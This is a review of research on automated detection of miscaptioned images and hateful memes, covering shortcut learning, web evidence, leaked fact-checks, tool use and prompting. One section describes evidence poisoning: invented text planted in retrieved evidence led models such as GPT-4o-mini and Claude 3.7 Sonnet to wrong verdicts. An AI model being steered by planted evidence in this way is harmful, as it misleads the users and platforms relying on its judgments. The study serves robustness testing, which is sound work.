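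One set of experiments used features already present in the posts: sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording is to a language model. The researchers split each dataset so that a feature was associated with one label in training and the other in testing. For example, most false posts might be negative in tone in training and positive in testing. When sentiment was reversed like this, DeBERTa's accuracy on Pheme, a set of Twitter rumours, was 31.0 percent, compared with 89.7 percent after training on a random sample of the same size. On a set of tweets about vaccines, accuracy fell only from 96.1 to 90.2 percent, and it rose for a few other combinations of dataset and feature.

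These drops show how readily a detector learns a misleading feature when that feature predicts the label in the training data, but not how much detectors trained on the original data rely on it. Wan and colleagues found that true and false posts mostly had similar sentiment, style and topics before the team rearranged the data.

In the other experiments, Llama 3, a language model, rewrote the posts to inject shortcuts. For example, it could make the wording simpler or more complex while keeping the claim the same. The link between wording and label again reversed between training and test. The table gives average accuracy across the 16 benchmarks.

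| Detector | Original posts | Injected word-choice shortcut | Same shortcut, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.1% | 7.0% | 63.4% |
| DeBERTa | 80.2% | 6.4% | 56.9% |
| CATCH (designed to resist bias) | 78.2% | 16.1% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 (prompted) | 58.8% | 56.9% | Not tested |

An accuracy of 7 percent means that the classifier had learned the link between wording and label almost perfectly, and that relying on it produced wrong answers. The prompted models' accuracy hardly changed, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that these models rely less on superficial patterns. But the prompted models were not trained on the altered posts, so they had no chance to learn the link. A fairer comparison would fine-tune them on the same data.

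In the proposed remedy, a language model rewrites every post before training and before classification. It can paraphrase the post, summarise its factual content or make its tone neutral. Paraphrasing removed most of the word-choice shortcut. The paper's largest reported improvement, 838 percent, is a rise in accuracy from 6.8 to 63.9 percent. When the injected shortcut was a general rewriting style, the best result for BERT was 44.1 percent, still below chance. The remedy also lowered accuracy by two or three points when there was little shortcut to remove, perhaps because rewriting sometimes changes the facts. Wan and colleagues evaluated it only on injected shortcuts, so its effect on shortcuts already in the data is unknown.

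Even perfect rewriting into neutral language would not help with the festival photograph, because the caption would still give the wrong year. Detecting that error requires finding out when the photograph was taken.

### From a photograph to a verdict

A reverse image search looks for web pages that contain the same picture or a close copy. For the festival photograph, it might return a news page from 2015. The system also searches for the words of the caption to see whether anyone else reported the event. If Thunberg did give a speech at the festival in 2022, the caption search will find genuine reports of it, which make the caption look credible but don't show when the photograph was taken.

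The system then removes duplicates, irrelevant pages and unreliable sites from the results, and compares the people, places and dates in the remaining pages with those in the caption. A page from 2015 that shows the same picture proves that the picture predates 2022, so the verdict should be "false" even if every report of the speech is accurate.

Xiao and colleagues compared several search methods by giving GPT-4o one type of evidence at a time. The table shows its accuracy on the 240 posts.

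| Evidence | All posts | Real posts | Fake posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 50.8% | 90.8% |
| Text found by searching for the caption | 87.1% | 97.5% | 76.7% |
| Images found by searching for the caption | 81.7% | 75.8% | 87.5% |
| Text found by reverse image search | 77.9% | 70.0% | 85.8% |
| Text found with queries written by a model | 77.5% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

Searching for the caption helped most overall, because it let the model confirm nearly all the real posts. But it also made the model miss more fake posts, and accuracy on those with out-of-context images fell from 93.8 to 77.1 percent. Xiao and colleagues explain that the search confirms the event in the caption, and the model then wrongly accepts the picture too.

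Reverse image search lowered accuracy less on these posts, to 83.3 percent. Using images found with the caption gave 85.4 percent, but the difference seems to be a single post. After reading the model's answers, Xiao and colleagues judged reverse image search the more useful of the two, because it finds pages about the picture itself instead of loosely similar pictures.

They then combined caption search with reverse image search and removed unreliable sites. On the other 2,160 posts, this system reached about 89 percent accuracy. SNIFFER, an evidence-based detector trained on NewsCLIPpings, reached only 56.1 percent, close to guessing.

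The evidence clearly contributes information that GPT-4o lacked. It may also provide an easy cue, because all the real posts come from CNN, Fox News, The Guardian and the BBC. The researchers excluded the websites they had used to build the dataset, but other outlets usually cover the same events. Labeling a post real whenever news outlets report something similar would therefore work well on XFacta, but it would fail on a true eyewitness post that no newspaper has covered and on an old photograph attached to a genuine news event.

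### Similarity in place of truth

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, tested how well such a rule can work. They built MUSE, a classifier whose only input is the six pairwise cosine similarities between the CLIP embeddings of the post's picture, its caption, the best-matching retrieved picture and the best-matching retrieved text. The system finds pictures by searching for the caption and finds text by reverse image search.

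MUSE was 90.0 percent accurate on NewsCLIPpings, compared with 88.4 percent for SNIFFER, which uses a large vision-language model, and 90.3 percent for RED-DOT, a network that learns to select relevant evidence. A version of MUSE based on decision trees kept most of its accuracy with only 710 training examples, so the pattern it uses must be simple.

The median similarities show the pattern, and also where it breaks down.

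| Similarity between | NewsCLIPpings, true | NewsCLIPpings, mismatched | VERITE, true | VERITE, mismatched | VERITE, miscaptioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and caption | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Picture and retrieved picture | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Caption and retrieved text | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

True pairs in NewsCLIPpings come from four popular news sites, so a search often returns the original article or one very like it. Searching with a mismatched picture returns pages about some other event. The classifier can therefore learn that a close match means "true" without using the content of the pages. The similarity between the picture and the caption gives 80.7 percent accuracy even without web evidence, because replacement pictures rarely fit the caption as well as the original.

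MUSE still separated VERITE's true pairs from its mismatched pairs with 80.5 percent accuracy, but accuracy was 51.2 percent when miscaptioned images replaced the mismatched pairs. It labelled 90 percent of the true pairs correctly but detected only 12 percent of the miscaptioned images. Changing 2015 to 2022 in a caption barely alters its embedding, and the image still matches the same pages. A larger network that received the embeddings along with the six scores did no better, at 51.8 percent.

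Web evidence is external knowledge in the full sense, and here it raised in-domain accuracy by about nine points, but it did so by strengthening a shortcut. Even if the evidence for the festival photograph included the correct year, a classifier that uses only similarity would still accept the false caption.

A classifier that can't check any facts also scores about 90 percent on NewsCLIPpings, so that score is not evidence of fact-checking. These results don't prove that SNIFFER or RED-DOT decides by similarity too.

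### Pages that already contain the verdict

A search can also return an article in which a professional fact-checker has already judged the claim. Researchers call this leaked evidence. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) argues that realistic evidence must be sufficient to refute the claim and must not come from an existing fact-check. A system trained with leaked evidence can learn to copy the verdict, which works on old claims but fails on new ones that nobody has checked yet.

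A platform can be right to copy the verdict of a reliable fact-check, since old hoaxes recirculate. But a test full of claims that have already been fact-checked overestimates how well the system will handle a false caption on the day it first appears.

In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) estimated how common leaks are. They trained a classifier on 91,632 articles to distinguish fact-checks from credible news and unreliable pages, then applied it to the evidence in existing benchmarks. It labelled 35.3 percent of the page titles retrieved for VERITE and 14.1 percent of those for NewsCLIPpings as fact-checks.

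The classifier is only 79.5 percent accurate on titles, so these shares need correcting. Suppose its errors are spread evenly, so that it wrongly labels half of 20.5 percent, or 10.25 percent, of other pages as fact-checks. If the true share is *p*, the measured share is

0.795*p* + 0.1025(1 − *p*)

Setting this equal to 0.141 gives a true share of about 6 percent for NewsCLIPpings, and setting it equal to 0.353 gives about 36 percent for VERITE. The leak in VERITE is therefore probably real and large, but much of the apparent leak in NewsCLIPpings could be classification error.

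VERITE's leaks occur because its false captions come from fact-checking articles, and a search returns those articles. The leaks may also explain why miscaptioned images have a higher similarity between caption and retrieved text than true pairs do, 0.46 against 0.32. A fact-check usually repeats the false claim in its title, often as a question, so its title resembles the false caption more than the true one. A classifier that treats similarity as a sign of truth would then accept a false caption because it matches the article debunking it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

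Removing the original fact-check isn't enough to prevent leakage, because other organisations check the same claim and newspapers report the result. According to *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, automatic filters that look for known web addresses and telltale phrases sometimes mistakenly remove pages about a related claim or general complaints about "fake news". Chrysidis and colleagues expect accuracy to fall when leaked pages are removed, but they did not test this.

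### AI-made pictures and planted evidence

A reverse image search depends on finding copies of a picture, but image generators can produce a new version that has none. Li, Wu and colleagues tested how this affects evidence-based detectors in *Drifting Away from Truth* (AAAI 2026). They took 2,000 true and 2,000 mismatched pairs from NewsCLIPpings and used GPT-4o and the image generator FLUX to create altered versions, for a total of 16,000 items. In one condition, they replaced each picture with an AI-made variant with the same general content, kept the caption, and repeated the web search with the new picture.

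They also contaminated the evidence with invented text that favoured the wrong verdict. The table shows accuracy for three general vision-language models, which received the evidence in their prompts, and three systems built for this task.

| System | Original pairs | AI-made pictures | AI-made pictures and planted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% | 72.4% | 66.7% |
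| Qwen-VL | 73.7% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CMIE | 90.9% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| LEMMA | 79.6% | 68.9% | 41.9% |

With AI-made pictures, GPT-4o-mini recognised only 35.7 percent of the true pairs, down from 75.6 percent, while its detection of false pairs rose slightly. Li and colleagues attribute more of the errors on true pairs to the models misreading the altered picture than to worse evidence, although a rule that treats missing matches as a sign of falsehood would produce the same pattern. In one case, GPT-4o-mini accepted a photograph of Prince Harry on military service but rejected the AI-made variant because the caption did not mention helicopters.

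Some of these errors may not be errors, because the benchmark labels a true story "real" even when an AI-generated picture has replaced the news photograph. Human reviewers agreed that the variants kept the original meaning, but a platform might reasonably treat an invented picture of a real event as misleading. Rewording the captions doesn't raise this problem and had little effect on accuracy.

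The systems failed more clearly on the planted evidence. Three of them fell below 50 percent, so the invented text led them to the wrong answer more often than not. In one example, a picture of an unrelated horse accompanied a caption about the trainer Nicky Henderson and his Cheltenham Gold Cup winner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected the pair when the evidence consisted of pages about horse breeding. After the researchers added a sentence that restated the caption, it accepted the pair and cited the close match between that sentence and the caption. Even a large model that can read the evidence therefore used the same similarity shortcut.

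Li and colleagues write that specialised systems such as CMIE and LEMMA held up better than general models because they filter their evidence. CMIE and SNIFFER lost little, but LEMMA lost 27.0 points, the most of all six. These losses also depend on the attack method, because the researchers put the false text straight into the evidence, whereas a real attacker would first have to get a search engine to return it.

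### Adding a forgery detector

Pixel-forgery detectors look for traces of editing or image generation, such as unusual noise or blending at the edge of a face. In *Fact or Fake?* (2026), Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues tested combining such a detector with web searches. In their evidence-based system, a vision-language model gathers evidence about the text and the picture separately. Two model instances then argue for and against the claim, and another decides. In a second version, they added the forgery detector's verdict and confidence to the evidence.

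The researchers used two benchmarks. MMFakeBench mixes false text, mismatched pairs and manipulated pictures, while DGM4 focuses on edited faces and altered text.

| System | MMFakeBench, F1 | DGM4, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery detectors alone | 0.25–0.53 | 0.33–0.49 |
| Evidence-based system | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Evidence-based system with forgery detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The detector lowered F1 by 0.07 on MMFakeBench and 0.04 on DGM4, though the paper's text gives the range as 0.04 to 0.08. Most false posts on MMFakeBench use unedited pictures, so the detector is often right to call them authentic. The system then treats that authenticity as support for the claim, even though an unedited picture, like the festival photograph, can accompany a false claim.

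On DGM4, the detectors often missed the forgeries. In one case, a detector confidently labeled a realistic face swap as real, and the system stopped examining the picture early. Both arguing models then cited this result alongside accurate news reports, and the system accepted the false post.

The experiment shows that an additional source of information can make a model's decision worse when the model treats it as evidence of the wrong thing. Forgery detection could still be useful if the system were told that "authentic" refers only to the image and not the caption, or if it used the detector's output only when the detector found a forgery.

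The study should also have compared its F1 of 0.81 with that of a classifier given only similarity scores. Its baselines are forgery detectors, which can't use the caption. A similarity-score classifier would be much harder to beat on a benchmark with many mismatched pairs.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test should use only evidence that dates from before the claim. *ClaimCheck* (2025) applies this rule to its web searches because later pages can include follow-up investigations or the fact-check that supplied the label. For the festival photograph, the rule would keep the news page from 2015 and remove any article that debunked the caption in 2022.

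*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) introduces WebFC, a test set of written claims with evidence from the web. The evidence excludes pages from fact-checking organisations and pages newer than the fact-check, but it can include pages newer than the claim. If a false claim appears on 1 March, the police deny it on 3 March and a fact-checker writes about it on 5 March, the denial remains in the evidence, even though a system judging the claim on 1 March would not have it.

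Search engines also apply date limits unreliably. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) cites research in which date-restricted searches still returned later pages. The paper instead dates the evidence that comes with a standard benchmark and separates what someone could have known at the time from what came later. Comparing a system's scores on the two parts would show how much it depends on hindsight.

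A model's training data can also leak the answer. XFacta's posts were new to GPT-4o, but a model trained in 2026 may have learned from articles that debunked them. Running each model without evidence gives a rough check for this. *RW-Post* (2025), a benchmark of image posts based on Snopes articles, has settings with no evidence, with fixed evidence, and with web searches that control for leaks, so researchers can compare all three on the same posts.

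Fact-checking pages need their own filter in addition to a date limit, because an old hoax may have been fact-checked before its latest appearance. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) removes results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and limits the search to pages published before the claim. It covers written claims about numbers, but the same procedure would work for captions.

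Neither filter removes the similarity shortcut, because an original news article is old and isn't a fact-check, so it passes both. Researchers also need a baseline like MUSE, trained on the same data and given only similarity scores from the same evidence. If that baseline scores 80 percent and a full system scores 82, the test provides almost no evidence that the system checks facts. The comparison is most informative on pairs of captions that share a picture but differ in a name, place or date, because a reverse image search returns the same pages for both. To classify both captions correctly, a system has to find the differing detail in the evidence or have learned it in training.

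A strict date limit can leave a true post about a breaking event without supporting evidence, because there may be no earlier coverage. The test should include such posts and allow the answer "not enough evidence". Otherwise, a system can learn to label claims without matching pages as false, and will then reject the first genuine photographs of any new event.

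## Giving the classifier tools for reading the image

A web search can find facts that aren't in the post, such as the year of a photograph. Other tools work only on the post itself. Text recognition transcribes the words in a picture, a captioner describes the picture in a sentence, and an object detector lists its objects and their positions. For the skunk meme, they might return "love the way you smell today", "a skunk standing on grass" and "skunk, centre". Training with such tools has raised in-domain scores, but the experiments rarely separate the tools' effect from that of the accompanying written reasoning. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested captions on counterfactual pairs, their classifier did worse.

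### Why re-reading a post can help

Let *X* be the post, *Y* its correct label and *g*(*X*) the output of a tool that receives only the post. Then

*I*(*Y*; *X*, *g*(*X*)) = *I*(*Y*; *X*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A classifier that already made perfect use of the post would gain nothing from the tool. This is true even of a captioner that recognises a famous building, because a perfect classifier would recognise it too. The equation doesn't cover a web search, whose results also depend on what other people have published.

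Real classifiers don't use all the information in a post. An image encoder may shrink the picture until small lettering is illegible, or the classifier may recognise the skunk but still classify the meme by its words. A caption puts "skunk" into the text next to "smell", where a model that relies mostly on text can use it. The skunk and rose memes have identical text, but their captions would differ, so even a text-only classifier could tell them apart if it were given the captions.

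Captions can also make the classifier worse. A caption like "an animal outdoors" leaves out the detail that matters, and a phrase that often appears in captions of hateful memes, such as "a woman in a kitchen", can become a new shortcut.

### Tool-MCoT

In *Tool-MCoT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) taught a small vision-language model, Gemma 3 4B, to moderate posts using all three tools. They gave each training post and the tools' output to a teacher model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote ten answers with reasoning for each post. They randomly kept one of the answers that reached the correct label and trained Gemma to reproduce it. For this they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

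Posts on which all ten answers were wrong went into the data for a final training stage. This stage used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers to the same input relative to each other. The reward gave a correct label four times the weight of correct formatting.

The table shows accuracy on Hateful Memes, on MMHS150K (tweets with pictures, in six classes) and on UnsafeBench (real and AI-made images, classified by type of unsafe content).

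| Version of Gemma 3 4B | Hateful Memes | MMHS150K | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 64.6% | 39.5% | 48.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 73.8% | 62.6% | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning with tools | 77.7% | 65.5% | 74.3% |
| The same, followed by GRPO | 80.8% | 66.2% | 76.7% |

On Hateful Memes, plain fine-tuning accounts for 9.2 of the 16.2 points gained. Reasoning with tools adds 3.9 points, equivalent to about 58 of the 1,500 test memes, and GRPO adds 3.1.

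The 3.9 points can't be credited to the tools alone, because Zhang and colleagues compared a model that had neither tools nor reasoning with one that had both. They didn't train a model to reason from the picture without tools, or to read the tools' output and answer directly. Gemma also learned from Gemini's interpretations of the memes, which may contain knowledge that Gemma lacked. They didn't separate these effects in the GRPO stage either, and they never tested removing one tool at a time.

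Keeping only answers with the correct label is also a weak check on the reasoning. On a two-class task, ten random guesses have a 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of including at least one correct label. Even if Gemini misread a meme and reached the right label only one time in ten, ten attempts would still have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing a training example. Gemma can therefore learn from explanations that are wrong but end in the right answer.

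One of the paper's showcase examples has this flaw. The meme pairs what appears to be a former Nazi crematorium with the phrase "doing o's with the smoke". A model without reasoning labelled it harmless. The model with tools flagged it, but explained the phrase as a euphemism for urination, when the joke is about blowing smoke rings. If the explanation reflects how the model decided, recognising the crematorium was enough for it to flag the meme. It might also flag the same photograph in a post commemorating the victims. A text counterfactual would show whether it does.

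In the other, more encouraging example, someone uses a reclaimed slur affectionately in what looks like a birthday greeting. The model without reasoning labelled the tweet racist, while the one with tools took account of the athletic setting and labelled it "not hate". This is consistent with correcting a word-based shortcut, but one selected case can't show how often that happens. Zhang and colleagues reported only overall accuracy and F1 on Hateful Memes, with no separate scores for its counterfactual pairs, and they didn't train a model on one dataset and test it on another.

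### Calling tools only for harder posts

Running every tool on every post is slow, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that chooses when to use them. In its training examples, the model answers at once if it could label the post correctly without tools. Otherwise, it always calls the captioner, and it also calls text recognition if the picture has words on it and the object detector if the picture contains more than five detected objects.

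On MMHS150K, this version called the captioner for 48 percent of posts, the object detector for 26 percent and text recognition for 20 percent. Average run time fell from 1.67 to 0.86 seconds per post, compared with 0.13 seconds for the untuned model. Accuracy fell from 65.5 to 63.4 percent.

The selective version kept only 0.8 of the 2.9 points that reasoning with tools had added to plain fine-tuning's 62.6 percent, although Zhang and colleagues describe performance as almost unchanged. It kept half of the gain in F1, scoring 65.1, compared with 62.5 for plain fine-tuning and 67.7 with all tools.

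The rule for skipping tools could also protect a shortcut. Suppose a slur predicts the label correctly in 90 percent of the training posts that contain it. Because the model can label those posts without tools, it is trained to answer them directly and to call tools on the other 10 percent. But it has to distinguish the two groups before any tool has run, and it can't do that if it relies on the slur. It will then probably skip the tools on the posts where they could have corrected it. Comparing how often the model calls tools on ordinary posts and on exceptions to the shortcut would test this.

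### Captions that lowered scores

Aggarwal and colleagues added captions from BLIP, an image-captioning model, to the training text of their RoBERTa-ResNet classifier. This lowered macro-F1 by 0.02 on average. In their published scores, macro-F1 fell by an average of about 0.05 in-domain and by less than 0.01 on other datasets.

A version of the classifier trained on HarMeme without captions was given them at test time. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.51 on MAMI and from 0.47 to 0.55 on Hateful Memes, but its score on HarMeme fell from 0.79 to 0.65. The extra text may simply have made it answer "hateful" more or less often, which would help on one dataset and hurt on another.

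The swap tests are more informative about shortcuts. The table shows macro-F1 for the classifier trained on Hateful Memes. Some of the tests added both a caption and the names of the famous people in the picture to the meme's text.

| Captions in training | Captions and names in the test | Image swaps | Text swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| No | Yes | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Yes | No | 0.33 | 0.53 |
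| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Training with captions shifted credit from the text to the image, but the classifier became worse at handling changes to the image. Supplying the names didn't fix this, even though many of the swaps depend on who is pictured. The classifier may have had too little training with names to use them.

These results are compatible with Tool-MCoT's because the systems are very different. Aggarwal and colleagues used a small network that combines two sets of features, while Gemma can read a caption as a sentence and was trained to reason about it. Tzelepi and Mezaris also added generated descriptions to a small classifier and found changes of less than a point in either direction. A caption may help only a model that can already connect it to the rest of the post.

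### Learning from tools without using them later

*Visual Program Distillation* (Hu, Stretcu and colleagues, 2023) uses tools only to produce training data. In its general method, a language model writes five short programs for each training question that call vision tools, such as an object detector. The researchers keep one program that returns the correct answer, and a language model rewrites the record of its steps as ordinary sentences. A vision-language model then learns to give the answer and to write out the steps as two separate tasks, so it can answer directly at test time.

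For Hateful Memes, the program captions the picture, transcribes its text and asks PaLM-2, a Google language model, whether the meme is hateful. The program was 69.7 percent accurate without any labels from the dataset. PaLI-X, a vision-language model with 55 billion parameters, had already learned from such programs on other tasks. It reached 77.6 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on the labels and 80.8 percent when it also learned the programs' steps.

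PaLI-X gets no extra input from tools at test time, so the 3.2-point gain must come from what it learned during training, either about reading memes or about PaLM-2's way of judging them. Hu and colleagues didn't compare these steps with reasoning written without tools, so the same question remains as for Tool-MCoT.

In one of their examples, the program classified a meme correctly but didn't mention the Black people in the picture, because the caption had left them out. A version of PaLI-X trained on the programs' steps without any labels did mention them, since it had access to the picture. A system that passes only the captioner's and text recogniser's output to a language model can't recover a visual detail that the caption omits.

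A score at this level doesn't require the large model or the programs. Mei and colleagues reached 82.1 percent without image-reading tools by training Qwen2-VL-7B, which is about an eighth of the size, with retrieved neighbours.

### Agents that choose their own tools

An agent is a system in which a model decides its next step as it works. *CompAgent* (Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses one to check images against a written policy. Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, an Anthropic model, reads the policy, calls a tool, reads the result and decides whether to call another, for up to ten steps. It then gives a verdict based on the image, the policy and the collected evidence. The tools include a captioner, detectors for faces, objects and text, and three complete safety classifiers.

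The agent had an F1 of 0.93 for the unsafe class on the test images of LlavaGuard, a dataset with nine categories of unsafe content, compared with 0.61 for Claude prompted directly. But one of the agent's tools is a classifier, also called LlavaGuard, that its developers fine-tuned for this task. The classifier scores 0.91 by itself, and the agent called it for almost every image, so most of the apparent benefit of tools comes from this classifier.

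UnsafeBench is a better test because it comes from a different source. The agent scored 0.76 on it, compared with 0.54 for Claude, 0.66 for LlavaGuard and 0.71 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a direct prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues also removed tools from the agent on the LlavaGuard dataset.

| Tools removed | F1, unsafe class |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| LlavaGuard classifier | 0.67 |
| Captioner | 0.68 |
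| Face, object and text detection | 0.71 |
| ICM Assistant (safety classifier) | 0.75 |
| Safe-CLIP (safety classifier) | 0.78 |

The ablation can't establish how much captioning or object detection contributes, although its scores suggest that every tool is essential. Without the captioner, the agent reportedly scores 0.68, but it still has LlavaGuard and would score 0.91 by copying LlavaGuard's answers. The figures without the detectors are also inconsistent. The reported precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.74 imply an accuracy of about 0.76 on a test set where 532 of 1,290 images are unsafe, but the reported accuracy is 0.87. The ablation may have used different images or contain errors.

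In one of the paper's examples, a tool helped with a likely shortcut. LlavaGuard flagged a picture of soldiers with weapons. The agent used the detected uniforms and helicopters to apply the policy's exception for lawful weapons, and correctly labelled the picture safe. To test such exceptions more widely, the researchers used images whose correct label changes between versions of the policy, so a rule based on the image alone must fail on some versions. The agent did only slightly better on these cases, with 94.0 percent correct compared with 93.4 percent for LlavaGuard.

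Some moderation systems can also search the web. An ablation on *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark with overlapping violations and changing rules, compared the language model Kimi K2 with and without web search. Search improved results slightly but consistently, and it added costs and delays. The researchers conclude that the benchmark is hard mainly because models must reason and follow the policy, not because they lack knowledge, and they recommend leaving search off in large real-time systems. That advice may not hold for photographs whose captions give a false date or place.

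Some systems described as agents with tools don't use image-reading tools. *ExPO-HM* credits LOREHM with "tool-calling capability", but in Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), *Towards Low-Resource Harmful Meme Detection with LMM Agents*, LOREHM's aids are similar labelled memes and written lessons. It has 50 labelled memes, and a vote among the labels of the five most similar to a new meme gives a provisional label. The model also tries to classify all 50 and writes general lessons from its mistakes. It then judges the new meme using both the vote and the lessons.

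LOREHM has a macro-F1 of 65.6 on Hateful Memes with LLaVA-34B. *ExPO-HM* reports 75.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model fine-tuned to output the label directly. But the smaller model learned from thousands of labelled memes, and LOREHM had 50. Older classifiers trained on equally few labels scored between 52 and 56 in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. The gap between 65.6 and 75.0 therefore mainly shows how much labels help and isn't evidence against tools.

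LOREHM's ablation fits the earlier results on retrieval. On Hateful Memes, adding only the vote lowered LLaVA's macro-F1 from 63.5 to 60.0, while adding only the lessons raised it to 64.2. On HarMeme's COVID-19 memes, adding the vote raised LLaVA's score from 60.0 to 70.0. Hateful Memes contains near-copies with opposite labels, which may again explain the difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA also relies too heavily on the vote, since the vote improved GPT-4o's results on both datasets.

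A larger model can make up for the missing labels. *Learn Before You Judge* lists a score of 75.8 on Hateful Memes for ALARM, an agent that uses a 72-billion-parameter model and summarises its own experience instead of being trained. The paper's directly fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scores about the same, at 75.2.

*PEST* (2026) gives GPT-4o eight labelled memes as examples and divides the work among three agents, which classify a meme, explain it and write a response to it. Removing agents barely changed the classification scores on Hateful Memes, whereas removing the examples lowered macro-F1 by 4.4 points. Removing all three agents did, however, reduce the explanations' measured similarity in meaning to the reference texts by 34 percent.

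## Asking a model to reason before it decides

Systems that use tools to read posts usually write out their reasoning too, so one can't tell from their scores whether the tools or the reasoning helps. Changing only a model's instructions gives a cleaner comparison, because its weights and input stay the same. With a label-first prompt, the model states its verdict and then explains it. With a step-by-step prompt, often called chain-of-thought prompting, it writes out its reasoning before giving the verdict. With a separate-description prompt, it describes the image without the text, explains the text without the image, and then judges the two together.

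A language model produces one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. An explanation that comes after the label therefore can't have influenced the label. When the explanation comes first,

P(label | post) = Σ P(explanation | post) × P(label | post, explanation)

where the sum runs over every explanation the model might write. A shortcut can enter through either factor. Take the compliment "love the way you smell today" over a picture of roses, and suppose that a model associates "smell" with insults. In 70 percent of attempts, it writes that the caption mocks someone's smell, and then flags the meme 95 percent of the time. In the other 30 percent, it writes that the caption is a compliment, and flags the meme 10 percent of the time. Altogether it flags the meme in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 69.5 percent of attempts. The reasoning comes before the verdict, but the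 shortcut has already shaped the reasoning.

Describing the image and caption separately might help because the model writes "roses" before it interprets the caption. If this cuts the share of mocking explanations to 20 percent, the model flags the meme in only 27 percent of attempts. It can't help if the model flags the meme regardless of what it has written. With the skunk version, it might even hurt, because two harmless descriptions can make the whole meme seem harmless.

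### Three prompts and seven models

Saha and colleagues tried these prompts on six open vision-language models and GPT-5.5, without training any of them. Their step-by-step prompt partly structures the reasoning, with headings for what the post shows, what the text implies in that setting, and the verdict. The table gives macro-F1 for GPT-5.5 and five of the open models on Hateful Memes and on MuPHI, whose harmful memes combine an image and a text that are each harmless alone.

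| Model | MuPHI, label first | MuPHI, step by step | MuPHI, separate description | Hateful Memes, label first | Hateful Memes, step by step | Hateful Memes, separate description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6 | 53.9 | 75.6 | 53.0 | 43.3 | 49.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 57.0 | 62.2 | 63.2 | 45.8 | 51.6 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3 | 55.9 | 71.1 | 55.2 | 46.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 48.8 | 48.3 | 75.5 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 60.5 |
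| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.9 | 52.6 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 40.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 67.1 | 68.3 |

On MuPHI, the separate-description prompt raised the six open models' scores by 17.5 points on average, while the step-by-step prompt raised them by 1.5. The larger gain may have little to do with combining image and text. With the label-first prompt, the open models recognised only 15 to 48 percent of the harmless memes, so any change that made them flag fewer memes would have raised their scores. The wording of the separate-description prompt could also have had this effect, because it leaves out the word "harm". The label-first and step-by-step prompts include an instruction to explain the "cross-modal harm mechanism", which suggests that there is harm to find.

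The improvement doesn't fully carry over to counterfactual pairs, which differ only in their text. The correct flip rate on MuPHI peaked at 35 percent across all the prompts. Even with one correct answer in each of the remaining pairs, accuracy on these pairs would be at most 35 + 65/2 = 67.5 percent. Qwen2.5-VL's score of 75.6 implies an accuracy of at least 75.6 percent on the balanced test set.

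The benefit of separate description carries over even less to memes from other sources. On Hateful Memes, it helped three of the six open models and hurt the other three, for an average gain of about 2 points. Qwen2.5-VL's macro-F1 rose only from 34.7 to 35.4 on Harm-C (COVID-19) and fell from 43.3 to 39.7 on Harm-P (US politics).

Asking models to reason step by step lowered the scores of six of the seven on Hateful Memes. Qwen3-VL-32B dropped from 63.1 to 40.6, a score so low that the model must have been giving most memes the same label. The instruction to explain what a text implies may lead models to find hidden insults in ordinary jokes, but the scores alone can't confirm this. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which its developers trained to reason, also scored lower on both datasets with the step-by-step prompt.

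With the separate-description prompt, GPT-5.5's score fell from 81.1 to 77.7, a net increase of three errors on MuPHI's 96 test memes. GPT-5.5 corrected two errors and made five new ones. If each of these seven changes had been equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a split at least this uneven would occur 45 percent of the time. However, all five new errors were harmful memes that GPT-5.5 classified as harmless. For one of these memes, it identified under both prompts that the image and text together sexualised someone, but it applied a narrower standard of harm with the separate-description prompt.

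### Correct descriptions that a model never joins

In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, an open model fails in this way. The meme shows a machine with two $100 bills coming out of it and the text "look like a million bucks". The model described a black electronic device with the bills "partially inserted and emerging from it" and explained that the phrase is an idiom for looking impressive or prosperous. Both statements are reasonable, but the model concluded that the meme was harmless because the idiom is positive and the device merely handles currency.

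The correct reading requires inferring that the machine is making the banknotes and that private individuals can't legally do that, so "look like a million bucks" praises counterfeits for looking real. The model wrote down the evidence but never used the picture to reinterpret the idiom. Its description may have contributed to the error, since it didn't say that the machine was printing the money and could equally have described a bank's note counter.

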